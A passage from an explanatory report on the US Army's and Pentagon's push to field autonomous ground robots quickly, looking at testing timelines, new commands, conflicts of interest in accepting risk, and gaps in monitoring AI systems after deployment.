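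The Army has since chosen nine companies for two projects, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Companies For New Autonomous Logistics, Breaching Prototyping Efforts*. Five will work on supply robots and four on breaching machines, which open a path through obstacles and minefields. Soldiers would follow the breaching machines closely and have to trust that the path is safe. Military Times reports that the Army plans to assess the breaching unit in early 2027.

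On 1 October 2026 Adam Telle, the acting Army secretary, ordered the creation of the Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists systems the Army wants to field faster, by fiscal 2028, including autonomous fires, combat vehicles and breaching systems. Fiscal 2028 runs from October 2027 to September 2028, which gives the Army one to two years. By the earlier calculation, testing ten robots for eight hours a day would take more than a year just to show that a deadly failure happens less than once in 10,000 hours, and any major software change could mean starting the test again.

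Defense Daily's *Army To Establish New Command, Acquisition Office For Autonomous Systems* says the head of the new acquisition office must field these systems rapidly. That official also seems likely to inherit the authority to accept Serious risks, because the Army is replacing its programme executive officers with posts of this kind. The same person would then have to decide whether to accept a robot's risks while under pressure to field it quickly.

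The wider Pentagon is moving the same way. Hegseth wants a joint Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo sets the first deadlines. Support in Congress looks doubtful, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. National Law Review reports that a Senate committee's bill would create a similar command and give it authority over operational testing. Unless Congress kept the testers separate, an organisation whose purpose is to field robots would also judge whether they were ready.

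Monitoring after approval also looks weak. In October 2026 GAO, Congress's auditor, published a review of how the Pentagon oversees AI. It surveyed officials from ten AI projects, not necessarily ground robots, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Military Times adds that the division responsible for this work had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

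One new rule helps. Since 8 September 2026, a human has had to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical code in the Pentagon's software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must also record which AI models they used. A reviewer can still miss an error, but the record would help investigators trace a turret fault to the change that caused it.

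Moving quickly also has benefits. Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, the retired soldiers who doubt that a brigade can spare an operator for every robot, want brigades to train at home with many robots before the technology is perfect, so that they find the failures there. That would answer Quinn's complaint that the Army could not develop tactics with three machines. The robots would also build up hours of use beside soldiers while no enemy is present. Early training should use unloaded guns and low speeds, because an injury then would be hard to justify.
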